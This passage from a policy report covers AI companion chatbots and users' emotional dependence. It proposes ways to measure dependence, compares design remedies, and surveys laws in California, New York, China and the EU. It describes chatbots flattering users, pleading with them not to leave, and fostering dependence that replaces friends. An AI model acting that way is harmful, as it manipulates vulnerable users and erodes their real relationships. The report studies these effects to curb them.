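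| Return on Flourishing | No field trial | Months to years | High for the ratio, lower with the safeguards |
| Community indicators | Varies; links to chatbot use largely untested | Months to years | Low for one company, but other causes are hard to exclude |

The quickest measures are generally the easiest to game, which is awkward for developers who want a score before every release.

### A minimal test plan

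The following plan combines these measures, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Before release, a developer would run each of INTIMA's messages through the chatbot several times and extend some into long conversations. Human raters would check a sample of the AI judge's ratings, especially those on grief, loneliness and mental illness. Bad results would be a reason to hold back the release, and even good results would only justify starting a trial with people.

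In that trial, independent researchers would randomly assign willing adults to use the new chatbot or no chatbot for six months. For people who already use one, a period without it could provide the comparison. The researchers would measure loneliness, social ties and coping in both groups at the start, every two months during the trial, and three months after it ends. They would also track dependence among chatbot users and, with permission, ask a friend or relative of each participant about the help the two had given each other.

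The researchers would decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, such as 0.1 standard deviations in social ties. The chatbot would pass only if the trial's confidence interval excluded any larger loss. Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a trial with too few people could find that even if the chatbot caused a larger loss. If the chatbot truly had no effect, about 1,570 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of passing. If only 39% finished, as in the trial by Fang and colleagues, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,100 people in total.

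The same limit should apply separately to isolated people, to test whether harm falls mainly on those with the least support. If isolated people made up a fifth of the sample, each group would have only about 314 of them, too few for a reliable answer, so the researchers would need to recruit more.

To test durability, the researchers would vary how much notice participants received before access ended and whether they got help finding other support. A month later, they would measure distress and ask where participants had turned instead. If the chatbot passed, the researchers could then use a staggered rollout to test its effects on communities.

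Reply scores and social outcomes could still move in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces a mediocre chatbot with a better one, and a typical user's week changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that reinforce companionship | 10% | 5% |
| Replies received per week | 100 | 300 |
| Reinforcing replies received per week | 10 | 15 |
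| Times the user asks a friend for help | 5 | 2 |

The new chatbot would score better on INTIMA because a smaller share of its replies reinforce companionship. But the user receives more of those replies in total, because the new chatbot is useful enough to consult three times as often. The user also asks friends for help less often, and those friends may feel less able to ask for help in return. Removing the 15 reinforcing replies would give the chatbot a perfect score on that measure, but the user might still ask friends for help three fewer times.

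## What can designers and lawmakers do?

Designers can change how a chatbot talks, how long people use it, what it remembers, which replies training rewards, and how a product ends. Researchers have tested changes to how a chatbot talks on people for up to a month. They have hardly tested the other remedies, including the regular reminders that several laws now require. Most of the legal duties in force in the United States in December 2026 apply within a single conversation, while China also forbids companies from making users' dependence a goal of their services.

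### A less personal and less flattering manner

Changing a chatbot's manner first affects the feedback loop within a conversation. Developers can make a chatbot less relationship-seeking through written instructions, further training or a steering vector like the one Kirk and colleagues used. In their four-week trial, a less relationship-seeking manner prevented signs of dependence in about one person in 23 without worsening average mental health, although people felt slightly less positive after each conversation.

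Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a small reduction in an extravagantly affectionate companion's warmth might make its users more attached. Extreme coldness has a drawback too, since saying goodbye to the coldest version left some people feeling worse.

Designers can also remove human-like cues from chatbots. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that simulated typing, recalled details and an affirming tone make people feel understood by a system that does not understand them. They propose "counter-anthropomorphic" designs that make the program's nature clearer. Their evidence, an audit of leading chatbots and reports of harm, does not show that users would become less attached without these cues. A company could test the effect of one cue by switching off the typing animation for a randomly chosen half of its users.

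Some proposals are further from being tested. In *R-CAGE*, Choi (2025) proposes spacing out a chatbot's emotional output so that users' feelings can subside. The idea comes from one person's experience of long conversations with chatbots, and Choi withholds the technical details others would need to try it.

To reduce sycophancy, developers can train a chatbot to acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing their account of events. Studies by Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to testing this approach. They suggest that a neutral chatbot leaves people slightly more satisfied with their social lives than a sycophantic one does, but gives them less of the care and recognition they want.

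Warmth and sycophancy are hard to adjust separately. Vecchione and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, especially when users disclosed a vulnerability. Developers who make a chatbot warmer therefore need to check whether it also agrees more readily, particularly with people in distress.

### Breaks, time limits and memory

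Breaks and time limits are meant to weaken the loop over weeks of use, but a reminder that appears only in long sessions can miss a strong habit. Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion for 110 minutes every night. She spends almost 13 hours a week with it but would never see a reminder set for two or three hours of continuous use. A reminder based on weekly use would reach her, but the company would have to track her use across sessions.

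The closest test of pop-ups that remind users to take a break is the two-week break from AI that Zhao and colleagues studied. The results support taking a break, but they are weak evidence for pop-ups that users can dismiss, because the participants had agreed to stop and were paid to do so. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may also change little, since many users who are attached to one already know this.

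A hard limit on use would be more likely to reduce it, but also more likely to hurt someone. It could cut off a frightened user at two in the morning, when they have nobody else to talk to. Designers could exempt crisis support from the limit, but some users might then learn to describe an ordinary bad night as a crisis.

Limiting an AI's memory is a weaker remedy for dependence than it might seem, because memory made no difference to most outcomes in the trials by Kirk and colleagues. Memory can also improve support. Quan and colleagues tested a companion for 14 days that stored users' recurring concerns, their corrections and the results of earlier advice. Users rated the conversations as more helpful over time, while the number of sessions showed no reliable trend. They also had problems when the companion forgot a correction or repeated advice that no longer applied.

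The study had only 19 participants and no group using a companion without memory, so it cannot show that memory caused the improvement. Quan and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and revise what a companion has stored, and decide how long it keeps the information. This would help a user whose companion has wrongly recorded that she hates her sister, but it would do less for someone whose companion has stored a delusion as fact, because that person would probably see no reason to delete the record.

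### Prompts towards other people

A chatbot can try to weaken the loop involving a user's social surroundings by suggesting a call to a friend, helping to write a message or finding a local group. Texting another student had benefits in the Canadian trial, so these prompts could help if they lead to real contact. None of the trials described earlier tested whether they do.

Interviews by Vecchione and colleagues suggest why general advice to talk to someone might fail. Some participants worried about wearing out their friends with complaints. One felt judged by people even while believing that those people were not judging. Others had moved for work or study and lost their friends and their therapist at the same time.

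People referred to a professional can also struggle to get an appointment. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 American survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients, and a reported average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in 2025. A useful prompt would have to offer something the person can do now, such as sending one short message or calling a free service. If the prompt replaced a sympathetic reply, the person could feel turned away again.

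Most of the participants began by using a chatbot for practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal conversations, often without noticing. A warning at sign-up, or a rule only for products sold as companions, would miss people who came for help with an email and started confiding months later.

### Training on delayed outcomes

Developers could change the training loop by rewarding replies that leave people better off weeks later. After a month, they would ask a random sample of users about their well-being and contact with others, then train a reward model to predict those answers. Training would then favor replies with good predicted outcomes, even if users gave them fewer thumbs-up.

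Later well-being is a slower and noisier signal than approval. In the invented example from the section on engagement, 80% of people approved of a reply that blamed the user's friends and 60% approved of a more helpful one. A company would need ratings from only about 80 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The two replies' effects on well-being also differed by 5 points. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 20, detecting that gap would take about 250 people per reply and a month of waiting.

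A single reply would rarely change anyone's score for the month by 5 points. If the true difference were half a point, the company would need about 25,000 people per reply to detect it. Comparing whole versions of a chatbot would be more practical, and companies already do this to measure return visits. They would still need answers from people who had stopped using the product.

OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would be a better measure than thumbs-up ratings. But satisfaction is not the same as well-being, because someone can be very satisfied with an AI companion that has replaced their friends.

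Developers can learn little from independent research. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less.

### Retiring a model or persona

When a company retires a model, it can give notice, keep the old version available for a while, let users save their conversations and help them find other support. These steps are meant to prevent the grief that followed earlier product changes. Keeping an old model running is expensive, however, and the company may be withdrawing it because it is sycophantic.

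A recent case in China shows that short notice can be inadequate when a service removes AI companions. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the assistants Doubao and Qwen shut down their user-made personas in July 2026, ten days after announcing it. Some people mourned personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry about losing a companion they saw as a lover. Some parents of young users were relieved.

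ByteDance, which makes Doubao, directed users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. That may soften the loss, but it does not widen their support beyond the company's products. Nobody compared ten days' notice with a longer period, so the case cannot show how much notice is enough.

### What developers report

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or roughly 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users. After an update to GPT-5, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory replies in such conversations had fallen by about 80% in ordinary use.

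Clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI found that the GPT-5 update gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the 94% fall implied by the automated test (from 50 failures per hundred to 3). The automated test used a different baseline, an earlier GPT-5, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on automated scores alone. None of these figures measures whether users became less dependent. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

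Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower on its tests of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions than a model from earlier that year. A month before, it had promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring back a retired model but does not give users access to one.

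OpenAI relies partly on separate settings for teenagers. According to Just Security, ChatGPT may place users it judges to be under 18 in a version that limits sexual or romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. If a teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI may notify a linked parent and, rarely, the police. These measures address dangerous moments and content more than a growing habit of using the chatbot.

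### The laws as of December 2026

The table separates duties that apply within a conversation from those that concern longer-term effects. Two of the six laws had not yet taken effect.

| Law | In force | Within a conversation | Longer-term effects | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Crisis referrals; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Lawsuits by injured people |
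| California, SB 1119 | 2027, in stages | Time limits for minors; alerts to parents | Yearly risk assessments and independent audits | Legal liability for operators |
| New York, 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | Crisis referrals; notices that the user is not talking to a human | None | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law on minors | 1 January 2027 | No flattery or simulated relationship | No use of personal details from earlier sessions | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
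| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Reminders every two hours; no obstruction of exit | No design goal of dependence; safety assessments; notice of closure | Suspension; fines up to 200,000 yuan |
| EU, AI Act bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | The same, where harm builds up over time | Fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

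### California and New York

SB 243, whose enacted text appears in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant could qualify, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure which general-purpose products the law covers.

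SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It does not mention emotional dependence. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Operators will report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rise in that number could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

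California added to these rules in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to limit minors' time with chatbots and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. A late version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, removes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors and, from July 2027, requires a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified companion chatbot.

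SB 243's break reminders protect only users the operator knows are minors, so operators have little reason to find out users' ages. Adam's Law closes this gap by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

New York's 2025 law also covers adults. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and remind them every three hours if it continues. The operator need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Users cannot sue under it, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that any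 fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much more ambitious law in October 2026. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, give personal opinions, flatter them or ask unprompted questions about their feelings. It also may not encourage them to isolate themselves or keep the conversations secret. Several of these bans cover behaviors that Kirk and colleagues varied in their trials.

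The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants as well as companion apps. It applies to every user in New York until the operator has confirmed that the person is an adult. An adult who refuses an age check should therefore get the same restricted chatbot as a child.

One ban prevents a chatbot from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would stop a company from using old confidences to deepen the minor's bond with the chatbot. The ban also has a clear drawback, because the chatbot could not ask a 15-year-old on Thursday about the bullying she described on Monday, or notice that her mood had worsened all week. Its benefit is uncertain, since memory had little effect on attachment in the available trials, which enrolled adults.

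The restriction on engagement applies only to outputs that optimise engagement in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still choose the version of a model that brought the most teenagers back, as long as it kept those guardrails and avoided the other banned features.

### China

China's rules deal with dependence most directly, and they protect adults too. They cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, work assistants and education among the excluded services, as long as they involve no such interaction. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

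Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 bans excessive catering to users that leads to dependence or addiction, but it is unclear whether the catering must also damage the user's real relationships. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires both harms, while Just Security treats either as enough. If both are required, a regulator could not use this ban to protect a heavy user whose friendships were still intact.

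Other duties closely match problems found in the research. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would rule out the "one more thing" replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested. Providers must announce a closure in advance when they can, although the rules set no minimum notice. They also need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. This requirement could weaken the training loop.

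Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. As Just Security points out, the assessment includes how long people use the service but has no separate category for emotional dependence. A company could therefore pass without measuring emotional dependence, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

The largest fine, about $30,000, is trivial for a major company. Regulators' power to suspend a service and app stores' duty to check that companies have completed their assessments matter much more. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) had warned that the draft could impose significant burdens on companion makers. Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao responded by removing custom personas and keeping their general assistants. Smaller companion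 apps kept running, so some users may have moved to products with weaker safeguards.

Age checks have also been uneven. In its July 2026 policy, Maoxiang said only that it "may" verify age, and minors can register with an adult's details. The app's mode for minors offers just four personas, all tutors or homework helpers.

### The European Union and the US government

The EU's AI Act has no special rules for AI companions, but it bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act's explanatory text includes harms that accumulate over time, so the bans could in principle cover dependence that develops over months.

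In practice, a case would be hard to prove. A companion's plea not to leave may be manipulative, but in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues it delayed people by less than a minute. A regulator would have to connect many such replies to a serious harm, and researchers still lack the long-term evidence for that. Loneliness is also not on the list of vulnerabilities, although some lonely people would qualify because of their age or circumstances.

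The US government has mostly gathered information about companion chatbots. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of these chatbots and how they limit harm to young people. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

States have moved faster. Laws that take effect in Oregon and Washington in January 2027 restrict tactics used on minors, such as messages that simulate abandonment. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

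### Objections to these laws

Paternalism is a serious objection when a law protects adults from relationships they have chosen. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the Chinese and American approaches in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). In Xin's account, American law lets users decide what form their relationships with AI take and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach starts from the premise that users are vulnerable and tries to protect their real social relationships.

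The objection that rules override adults' choices applies to some duties more than others. A rule that makes a chatbot stop when the user says goodbye does what the user wants, as does a right to delete chat history, but removing a persona that an adult has talked to for two years overrides the user's wishes. Lawmakers who want to respect adults' choices could therefore begin with rules that let users leave easily, control what the chatbot remembers, and get notice before a service closes.

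Privacy objections are strongest against age checks and alerts. New York's 2026 law does not let operators rely on an adult's own statement of age. Operators must provide more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must delete the data promptly. These safeguards reduce the privacy risk, but adults must still prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot.

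Alerts to parents could save a life, but they could also stop a teenager from confiding in anyone. They would also produce many false alarms if threats of self-harm are rare. A similar trade-off arises in China, where Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) criticises the Measures for using too simple a test of vulnerability and argues that the test should include mental condition. That could protect a severely depressed 30-year-old, but only if the company found out about the depression.

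Businesses and policy analysts object that vague rules could take away useful support. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of New York's bill, arguing that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That claim is too strong for the final law, which bans certain features but lets companies offer minors an assistant without them. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing feelings with teenagers at all, which would hurt those with nobody else to ask.

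The evidence for many of these duties is also weak. The main experiments on attachment, sycophancy and farewells enrolled adults, while the strictest American rules protect minors. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, as lawmakers assume, but the size of any benefit is a guess. This is a better reason to test the rules than to do nothing, especially where a duty costs little and is easy to reverse. A legislature could let large companies randomly assign users to see reminders after one, two or three hours, and require the companies to publish the effects on users' sleep, social contact and time on the app.

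From January 2027, New York's law will give researchers another chance to study the effects of restricting chatbots. Seventeen-year-olds there should get the restricted versions, while 18-year-olds who pass an age check can use the full ones. Researchers could compare loneliness and friendships among people just under and just over 18. They could then subtract the difference between the same age groups in a state without such a law, because turning 18 changes much else in a person's life.
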